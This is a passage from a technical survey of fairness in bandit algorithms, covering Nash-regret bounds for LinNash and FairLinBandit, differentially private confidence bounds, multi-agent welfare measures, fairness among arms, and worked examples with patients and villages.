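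### The bounds for LinNash

After the opening phase, LinNash works in stages that double in length. In each stage, it computes a D-optimal design for the surviving arms, pulls them in those proportions, and drops any arm that looks clearly worse than the best. For a finite set, the margin after n such pulls is

6√( ν d ⟨x, θ̂⟩ log(T|X|) / n )

where |X| is the number of arms. Like the Nash confidence bound, it shrinks with the estimated reward.

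The number ν describes the spread of the rewards. A reward R with mean μ is ν-sub-Poisson if, for every real λ,

E[e^(λR)] ≤ exp( (μ/ν)(e^(νλ) − 1) )

A Poisson variable satisfies this condition with ν = 1, and any reward between 0 and B satisfies it with ν = B. The condition limits the variance to at most νμ, so the margin can be narrower when the mean μ is low. Normal rewards don't satisfy it. A nonnegative σ-sub-Gaussian reward does, with ν = σ²/μ. But Sarkar and colleagues point out that νμ then equals σ², so the margin no longer depends on the mean and the analysis fails.

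Sawarni and colleagues prove that Nash regret is at most of order

- √(dν/T) × log(T|X|) for a finite set of arms
- d^(5/4) √ν log T / √T for an infinite set

Both bounds have a further factor of log d when μ* log d exceeds 1. The second bound exceeds the lower bound of order d/√T by a factor of d^(1/4). In 80 dimensions, this factor is about 3 and multiplies the required horizon by about 9.

They tested LinNash against Thompson sampling, a standard randomised algorithm, on a problem with 10,000 arms, d = 80, a best mean of 0.5 and 50,000 rounds. LinNash's Nash regret fell notably faster. They tuned the parameters of both algorithms, so the experiment did not test LinNash as published, whose opening phase would take about 26,900 of the 50,000 rounds. The constants in the proof give a regret bound of about 69 for this problem, far above the largest possible regret of 0.5.

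### Where the extra d^(1/4) comes from

With infinitely many arms, the proof must bound the error of θ̂ in all directions at once rather than arm by arm. After the matrix V rescales the space, the error in any one direction is a weighted sum of the noise in the n rewards, with squared weights that add up to 1. Each reward has variance at most νμ*, so the weighted sum does too.

The inequality that LinNash relies on multiplies the largest single weight, which can be about √(d/n), by the weighted total of the mean rewards, which can be μ*√n, instead of using the sum of squares. This replaces the variance νμ* with √d × νμ*. Covering all directions requires a number of checks that is exponential in d, which adds a factor of d log T. The error of θ̂ is then of order d^(3/4) √(νμ* log T), and converting it into an error for a single arm adds another factor of √(d/n). The margin is therefore of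 order d^(5/4), and the excess d^(1/4) is the square root of the overstated √d.

An inequality that uses the variance, such as Bernstein's, would give a margin of order d √(νμ* log T / n) for the same rewards. It requires enough exploration that no single reward has too much weight, but LinNash needs that much anyway. The reward-dependent margin therefore does not cause the extra factor, although Sarkar and colleagues present it as the obstacle.

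The same inequality causes a problem for finite sets, because its proof is valid only if no weight is negative. Suppose arms a, b and a − b give rewards of 0 or 1 with means 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The D-optimal design pulls them equally often, and least squares estimates the third mean as one third of

(average for a) − (average for b) + 2 × (average for a − b)

After 100,000 pulls in total, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, nearly all of it from noise in a and b. The estimate has about a 22% chance of exceeding twice the true mean, but the lemma's bound on this chance is below one in ten million. The margin for a weak arm has to allow for noise in the strong arms. Using the best estimated reward in every arm's margin, as LinNash already does for infinite sets, fixes the argument without changing the rate.

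### FairLinBandit

Sarkar and colleagues also reached order d, with a different algorithm, FairLinBandit. It keeps the opening mixture but uses the data to decide when to stop exploring, as Welfarist-UCB does for separate arms. Let u = σd√(log T / t) after t rounds. On the good event, every arm's estimated reward is within about 6.9u of its mean. Exploration ends once the largest estimated reward, minus 6.9u, exceeds 30au, where a is 1 for p ≥ −1 and |p| for lower p. The algorithm checks this only at the end of blocks that double in length, and it keeps all its data from one block to the next.

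Exploration therefore lasts on the order of a²σ²d² log T / μ*² rounds. With d = 10, σ = 0.5, μ* = 1 and a horizon of T = 100 million rounds, exploration takes at least 400,000 rounds.

The second phase can use an ordinary linear bandit algorithm. One option, LinUCB, picks the arm with the largest value of

⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

where β is about 2σ√(d log T). The factor √d in β comes from covering all directions. The noise has variance at most σ² in each of them, so there is no overstated √d to carry along. As in Welfarist-UCB, the stopping rule ensures that each person in this phase loses at most half of μ*.

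To bound the total loss, the proof uses the fact that the squares of √(xᵀV⁻¹x), added up over all rounds, come to at most order d log T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the terms themselves add up to at most order √(dT log T). Multiplying by β and dividing by T gives σd log T / √T. Exploration adds a term of no higher order, up to logarithms. The result is

Nash regret of order σ d log T / √T

This matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Unlike LinNash, the algorithm also allows individual rewards to be negative.

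The second phase can use other algorithms if the stopping rule matches their margins. For k arms in d dimensions, the SupLinUCB algorithm has a guarantee of order σ√(d log(kT) / T). Thompson sampling has a weaker bound on its loss per round, and its guarantee is of order d^(3/2)/√T.

For p ≥ 0, the Nash regret bound carries over. For negative p, the bound is of order

σ d^(1 + |p|/2) × max(1, |p|) × log T / √T

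The extra power of d comes from exploration, when a round's expected reward can be as low as μ*/(2(d + 1)). In ten dimensions, moving from p = 0 to p = −2 multiplies the regret bound by 20, including the factor |p|, so the same guarantee requires 400 times as many rounds.

Sarkar and colleagues left open whether this is the best possible for p below −1. Separate arms are a special case of linear ones, so the lower bound that *Price of Fairness in Bandits* proved six months later also applies here, with k = d. At least for d ≥ 8, regret on some problem must therefore be at least of order σd^(|p|/2)/√T. The lower bound on average regret also applies, so regret must be at least of order d/√T. Ignoring |p| and logarithms, the remaining gap is a factor of d below p = −2 and √d at p = −1.

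### Tests on search data

Sarkar and colleagues built their test problems from two public collections of ranked search results. In the first, from Microsoft, they averaged the features of all documents at each rank position, which gave 908 arms. They reduced these to ten dimensions, fitted θ*, and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. Over 100 million rounds, both versions of FairLinBandit reduced Nash regret faster than LinNash. The version based on LinUCB also did better than the version that eliminates arms in stages, at p = 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. However, it took 16 hours, while the staged version and LinNash each took a little over an hour.

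At ten million rounds, LinNash was unstable. Sarkar and colleagues explain that its margins grow faster than linearly with d and were too wide to eliminate bad arms. That explanation describes the version for infinite arm sets, although this problem has only 908 arms. With the published constants, ν = 1 and a best estimate of 1, the infinite-set margin at the end of exploration is 2.4, so LinNash cannot eliminate any arms. The finite-set margin is 0.42. The comparison therefore probably makes LinNash look worse than it needs to. The Gaussian noise also violates LinNash's assumptions.

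In both papers, everyone has the same set of arms. In a contextual bandit, each person has different features, so the best mean varies from person to person and μ* is no longer a common benchmark. Someone for whom no treatment works well would have a low expected reward even if the algorithm always chose their best arm. The algorithm could recompute the opening mixture for each person, but the stopping rule depends on a single best mean. Sawarni and colleagues suggested future work on contextual bandits and on Markov decision processes, where each choice also affects later situations.

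### Keeping outcomes private

A patient's outcome can leak even if the clinic never publishes it, because it affects which treatments later patients get. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, which is about 1.22 when ε = 0.2. In a bandit, the data are the rewards and the output is the sequence of arms.

The opening phase, which protects early patients' prospects, also keeps rewards private because it chooses arms at random. Privacy is harder to protect once the algorithm acts on what it has learned. *DP-NCB* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) adapts the Nash confidence bound to k separate arms with private rewards by adding Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

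In the global model, patients give the clinic their true outcomes, and the algorithm adds the noise. One reward between 0 and 1 can change an average of n rewards by at most 1/n, so the algorithm adds noise of scale log T/(εn) to the average. The factor log T accounts for the use of the same reward in several releases. In the local model, patients don't trust the clinic with their true outcomes, so each adds noise of scale 1/ε before reporting. At ε = 0.2, this noise has a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with at most 0.5 for the reward itself.

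The margin must cover the added noise. With μ̃ for the noisy average, the two margins are

global: 6√(2μ̃ log T / n) + 3.1 (log T)² / (εn) + 10 (log T)^(3/2) / (√ε n)

local: 6√(2μ̃ log T / n) + 5√(log T / n) / ε + 19 (log T)^(3/4) / (√ε n^(3/4))

For an arm with an average of 0.5 after 100,000 pulls, with T = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.11 in the global model and 0.42 in the local model, compared with 0.03 for the basic version of NCB. In the global model, the extra terms shrink like 1/n and eventually become negligible. In the local model, the term with 1/ε shrinks only like 1/√n and does not depend on μ̃. The local version therefore loses the main advantage of the Nash confidence bound, and its exploration phase grows with 1/μ*² rather than 1/μ*.

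Sarkar and colleagues prove these bounds on Nash regret:

| Model | Regret without privacy | Added cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Global | √(k log T / T) | k (log T)² / (εT) |
| Local | √(k log T / T) | √k (log T)² / (ε√T) |

Known lower bounds for private algorithms are of order k/(εT) in the global model and √(k/T)/ε in the local model when ε is small. Both upper bounds match these up to logarithmic factors. An anytime version adds at most another factor of log T.

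Sarkar and colleagues conclude that, ignoring logarithms, global privacy adds little regret unless ε is below about √(k/T). But the logarithms matter at realistic horizons. With 50 arms, a million rounds and ε = 0.2, ε is well above √(k/T), which is 0.007, yet the privacy term in the bound is 0.048, larger than the other term, 0.026. The global bound also seems to lack a factor of log k. If only one arm is good, each person in the exploration phase has an expected reward of μ*/k, and that phase alone adds regret of order k log k (log T)² / (εT).

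The privacy proof for the global version also has a gap. It assumes the exploration phase releases no information, but the sequence of arms shows when that phase ends, and the algorithm decides when to end it by comparing a noisy total with a threshold after every pull. Suppose exploration continues after an arm's true total has passed the threshold. Raising one earlier reward from 0 to 1 then changes the probability of continuing by a factor of e^(ε/log T) at each test of that arm. After more than log T such tests, the combined factor exceeds e^ε. Such runs are very rare, but the definition of privacy covers every possible output. The standard remedy is to add noise to the threshold as well.

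In simulations with 50 arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and ε = 0.2, the global version had lower Nash regret than an earlier private form of UCB at long horizons, and the local version clearly outperformed a local form of UCB. Regret rose as ε fell, and NCB without privacy always did best.

Another experiment used the two-arm problem on which plain UCB fails, with horizons up to 1,000. The private UCB algorithm had very high Nash regret, and the global version of DP-NCB had much lower regret. But DP-NCB's printed rule ends exploration only when some arm's noisy total reward exceeds 1600(9 log T + (log T)²/ε), which is about 481,000 at T = 1,000. If the simulation used that rule, the algorithm chose an arm uniformly at random in every round and had a Nash regret of about 0.5. With 50 arms and a best mean of 1, exploration under the same rule would take more than 150 million rounds.

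## Fairness across rounds, among people in one round, and among arms

The word "fairness" has at least three meanings in bandit research, depending on whose treatment researchers compare. Researchers use the power mean of m_1, …, m_T to compare people served one after another. Others compare several people affected by the same decision, or the arms themselves, which may be job applicants or advertisers. Barman and colleagues noted in 2022 that most earlier work protected the arms and described their own aim as fairness across time.

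| Kind of fairness | Who has a claim | Best policy if the means were known |
|---|---|---|
| Across rounds | T people, one per round | always pull the best arm |
| Within a round | N people affected by every pull | usually a lottery over the arms |
| Among arms | the k options | depends on the rule |

### Several people affected by one decision

A company that changes its working hours affects all its employees, and they may disagree about which schedule is best. Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021) model such decisions in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*. Every pull gives each of N people a reward, and an arm's mean reward can differ from person to person. There may be no arm that is best for everyone, so the algorithm looks for the best set of probabilities for pulling the arms.

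Suppose Ann gets 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and Ben gets the opposite. Always pulling the same arm gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so Nash welfare is √(1 × 0) = 0. Pulling each arm with probability 0.5 gives each person an expected reward of 0.5, so Nash welfare is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The average expected reward is 0.5 under both policies.

With larger groups, the best lottery reflects their sizes. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, four people want the first arm and six want the second. If the first arm is pulled with probability x, the product of the ten expected rewards is x⁴(1 − x)⁶, which is largest at x = 0.4. Maximising the average would mean always pulling the second arm, which would leave four people with nothing.

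This measure applies to each round separately. If the company alternated between Ann's arm and Ben's on a fixed timetable, Ann and Ben would each average 0.5 over the year, but Nash welfare would be 0 in every round.

### How the rates depend on the number of people

Hossain and colleagues define welfare as the product of the N expected rewards, without taking the N-th root. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022) keep that definition in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) use the geometric mean itself in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. The table gives their bounds on total regret over T rounds, omitting logarithmic factors.

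| Source | Welfare | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, UCB version | product | Nk√T, or √N k^(3/2) √T |
| Jones and colleagues, efficient algorithm | product | √(NkT) + Nk |
| Jones and colleagues, slower to compute | product | √(kT) + N²k |
| Zhang and colleagues | geometric mean | k^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N) + k |

When the means are known, the same lottery maximises both the product and the geometric mean, but the product shrinks quickly as N grows. In the ten-person example, the best lottery has a geometric mean of 0.51 and a product of only 0.0012. Always pulling the majority's arm therefore adds only 0.0012 to the product regret each round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the efficient algorithm's bound rules out that policy only after about 14 million rounds.

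Jones and colleagues use this shrinkage in their proof. If many people have expected rewards well below 1, the product is so small that the round can add almost no regret. In the remaining rounds, most expected rewards are near 1, and the algorithm uses a confidence margin that narrows as an observed average approaches 1.

The geometric mean is harder to learn because the N-th root is very steep near zero. In the hard example of Zhang and colleagues, everyone except the first person gets 1 from every arm. The first person gets an average of k/T from one arm and 0 from the others. With ten people, two arms and T = 10,000, the better arm gives the first person an average of 0.0002, or about two rewards in 10,000 pulls. The best possible welfare is 0.0002^(1/10), or about 0.43. An algorithm that cannot tell the arms apart can do no better than choosing each with equal probability, which gives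 welfare of about 0.40, so it loses about 0.03 in every round. If welfare is measured by the product instead, the loss per round is only 0.0001.

When each round serves one person, very low means are harmless because regret cannot exceed the best mean, μ*. When each round serves several people, welfare can be 0.43 even though one person's best mean is 0.0002. This is why average regret falls only as T^(−1/N). With ten people, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve this dependence on T, at least when N is no smaller than log k. To reach this rate, they use a margin that shrinks with the observed average, like the Nash confidence bound, plus a term of order 1/n. With an ordinary margin, their analysis gives only T^(−1/(2N)).

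These results assume that the means stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose the rewards, and welfare depends on the actual rewards available in each round, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes. In their example, one of two people always gets a reward of 1. The first arm would reward the other person in 40% of rounds, and the second arm would do so in 50%. The best lottery over the arms depends on the overlap, meaning how often both arms would reward that person in the same round. If the overlap is 30% of rounds, the first arm should have probability 0.20, but if it is 20%, the first arm should have probability 0.31. An algorithm that pulls one arm per round never observes the overlap. If it could see every arm's rewards after each round, it could achieve total regret of order √T.

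### Equal rewards or an equal say

In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) object that welfare measures do not account for who had a say in the decision. Under their rule, each of N people controls 1/N of the probability of choosing an arm and places it on their favourite. Each person's expected reward is then at least 1/N of what they would get if their favourite arm were always chosen.

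For Ann and Ben, this again produces the even lottery. But suppose a third arm gives each of them 0.9. Maximising Nash welfare then means always pulling the third arm. The procedural rule never pulls it, because it is nobody's favourite, so each person gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for equal influence and report that the losses were small in their experiments. In this example, the rule is attractive only to someone who values having a say for its own sake.

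*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) instead guarantees each person a minimum reward and measures lost welfare and lost fairness as separate regrets. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses Nash welfare when people give feedback only by comparing two options at a time, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses it when rewards have several components that people weigh differently.

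### When the arms have a claim

Fairness among arms matters when the arms are people with an interest in being chosen, such as loan applicants, rather than drugs. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) treats the arms as such applicants. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round, the algorithm gives arm i a higher chance of being chosen than arm j only if arm i has the higher mean reward (μ_i > μ_j).

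Always picking the best arm satisfies this rule, so the conflict arises only during learning. UCB breaks the rule by favouring arms with few pulls, as it did in the earlier trial when it chose a treatment averaging 0.50 over one averaging 0.70. If the true means are in the same order as the averages, that choice was unfair to the better treatment.

FairBandits, the algorithm of Joseph and colleagues, gives two arms the same chance of being chosen if their confidence intervals overlap or are linked by a chain of overlapping intervals. Suppose three applicants have the intervals 0.20–0.45, 0.40–0.65 and 0.60–0.85. The third is clearly better than the first, but the second overlaps with both, so all three must have the same chance.

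These chains can last a long time. If the means of k arms are spaced 1/k apart, separating neighbours takes about k² pulls of each arm, or k³ rounds in total. Until then, the algorithm picks at random and loses almost half the best mean per round. Joseph and colleagues prove that any algorithm that follows the rule can be delayed by on the order of k³ rounds. Their own algorithm has total regret of order √(k³T), up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, the delay is on the order of 1,000 rounds, compared with 10 for an unrestricted algorithm.

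The rule still gives early patients some protection. FairBandits picks at random among the arms it has not dropped. When all the confidence intervals hold, it never drops the best arm, so each patient has at least a 1/k chance of getting that arm.

Other rules guarantee each arm a minimum share of pulls. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) gives arm i a quota r_i below 1/k and requires at least r_i × t pulls, rounded down, by every round t. In one of its examples, an algorithm might show a housing advertisement mostly to men because that earns more revenue, and a quota would ensure that women see it too. Patil and colleagues defend quotas by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own abilities and circumstances.

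Regret here is measured against the best policy that meets the quotas. With UCB, this regret stays below a constant for large T because the pulls required by the quotas eventually provide all the exploration UCB needs. If an arm has a quota of 10% and a gap of 0.5, its guaranteed pulls exceed the number UCB needs after about 2,500 rounds. Ordinary average regret in this case never falls below 0.05, the average reward lost per round by meeting the quota.

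Meeting a quota does not ensure fairness across rounds. If a useless drug has a 10% quota, giving it to every tenth patient makes Nash welfare 0, because those patients are certain to get it. Choosing one patient at random in each block of ten meets the same quota and avoids this.

### Patients who respond differently

The across-rounds measure uses only the mean of the chosen arm, averaged over the whole population. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene variant that affects one of two drugs:

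| | Non-carriers | Carriers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Drug 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If everyone gets drug 1, every m_t is 0.65 and p-mean regret is zero for every p. But the patients' chances are 0.95 and 0.35, whose geometric mean is 0.58. By that standard, drug 2 is better, at 0.60. The formula uses only the average chance in each round, which is higher for drug 1, so it does not reflect the carriers' losses, however low p is.

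Someone could defend 0.65 as each patient's chance before anyone knows who carries the variant. That defence extends the ex-ante view beyond the luck of the trial to the patient's biology, which the trial did not randomise.

If doctors can test for the variant, they can give each patient the better drug, which raises the geometric mean to 0.75. If they cannot, the two groups are like two people affected by one policy, and a lottery is best. Giving drug 1 with probability 0.34 yields chances of 0.72 and 0.51 for the two groups, with a geometric mean of 0.61. No algorithm for the across-rounds problem is designed to find this lottery, because the problem's benchmark is a single best arm.

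### A group that always arrives early

Exploration mostly affects the first people served, and they may have something in common. For example, a trial might begin at one hospital, or a solar programme in one village. In the earlier example run, 100 people had a prospect of 0.1 and 900 had 0.9, so Nash welfare was 0.72. By the symmetry axiom, it would be the same whether the 100 came from all over the region or were the entire population of one village.

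For any value of p, welfare is therefore the same whether or not the 100 people who fared badly were neighbours. One alternative is to average the prospects within each village, then take the geometric mean over villages. With ten villages of 100 people, welfare is 0.82 if the bad prospects are evenly spread and 0.72 if one village has them all. This method requires someone to decide which groups count. Where possible, enrolling people in random order avoids that decision by giving everyone the same chance of being enrolled early.

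### A person who returns

The model also treats each visit as a new person. Suppose 100 patients make ten visits each, and 100 of the visits are bad, worth 0.1, while the other 900 are good, worth 0.9. If each patient has one bad visit, everyone averages 0.82. If ten patients have only bad visits, they average 0.1 and the rest average 0.9. The geometric mean over visits is 0.72 in both cases, but the geometric mean of the patients' averages is 0.82 in the first and 0.72 in the second.

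Whether to average outcomes across a person's visits depends on the treatment. For daily pain relief, good days can partly make up for a bad one, but a later cure cannot undo permanent damage. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work on bandits with several objectives that applies the welfare function to cumulative rewards instead of to each round. Applying that approach to people would give each patient equal weight, whereas the across-rounds formula gives someone who makes half of all the visits half of the total weight.

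### The case for the simpler model

The model allows people to respond differently to the same arm. If one arm is best for everyone, always pulling it is right for each person, even if some benefit less than others. If drug 2 in the gene example had chances of 0.60 and 0.20, drug 1 would be better for both groups. The carriers would still fare worse, but no choice between these drugs could prevent that. Krishna and colleagues make a similar assumption about solar panels. They expect roof orientation and local weather to matter slightly, with one technology likely to be best on average across the region.

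When people share the same means, low regret also protects groups that nobody has identified. Let a group make up a fraction g of all rounds, and let G be the geometric mean of its prospects. Nobody outside the group has a prospect above μ*, so M_0 is at most (μ*)^(1−g) × G^g. Rearranging gives

G/μ* ≥ (M_0/μ*)^(1/g)

The same argument works for other values of p. If regret is 1% of μ*, a group's own power mean is at least the following fraction of μ*:

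| Share of all rounds | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |

These guarantees hold at once for every group of a given size, whether it is a village, an ethnic group or all the visits of one returning patient. The algorithm does not need to collect sensitive data, and nobody has to choose which groups matter. Lowering p extends the protection to smaller groups, but reaching the same percentage of regret may then take longer.

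The bound still guarantees little to very small groups. With two treatments, a million patients, μ* = 1 and regret of √(k/T), or 0.0014, it guarantees a hospital with 14,000 patients about 90% of μ* at p = 0. For a hospital with only the first 100 patients, it guarantees less than a millionth of μ* at p = 0 and about 7% at p = −1, so those patients' protection comes from random exploration rather than the bound.
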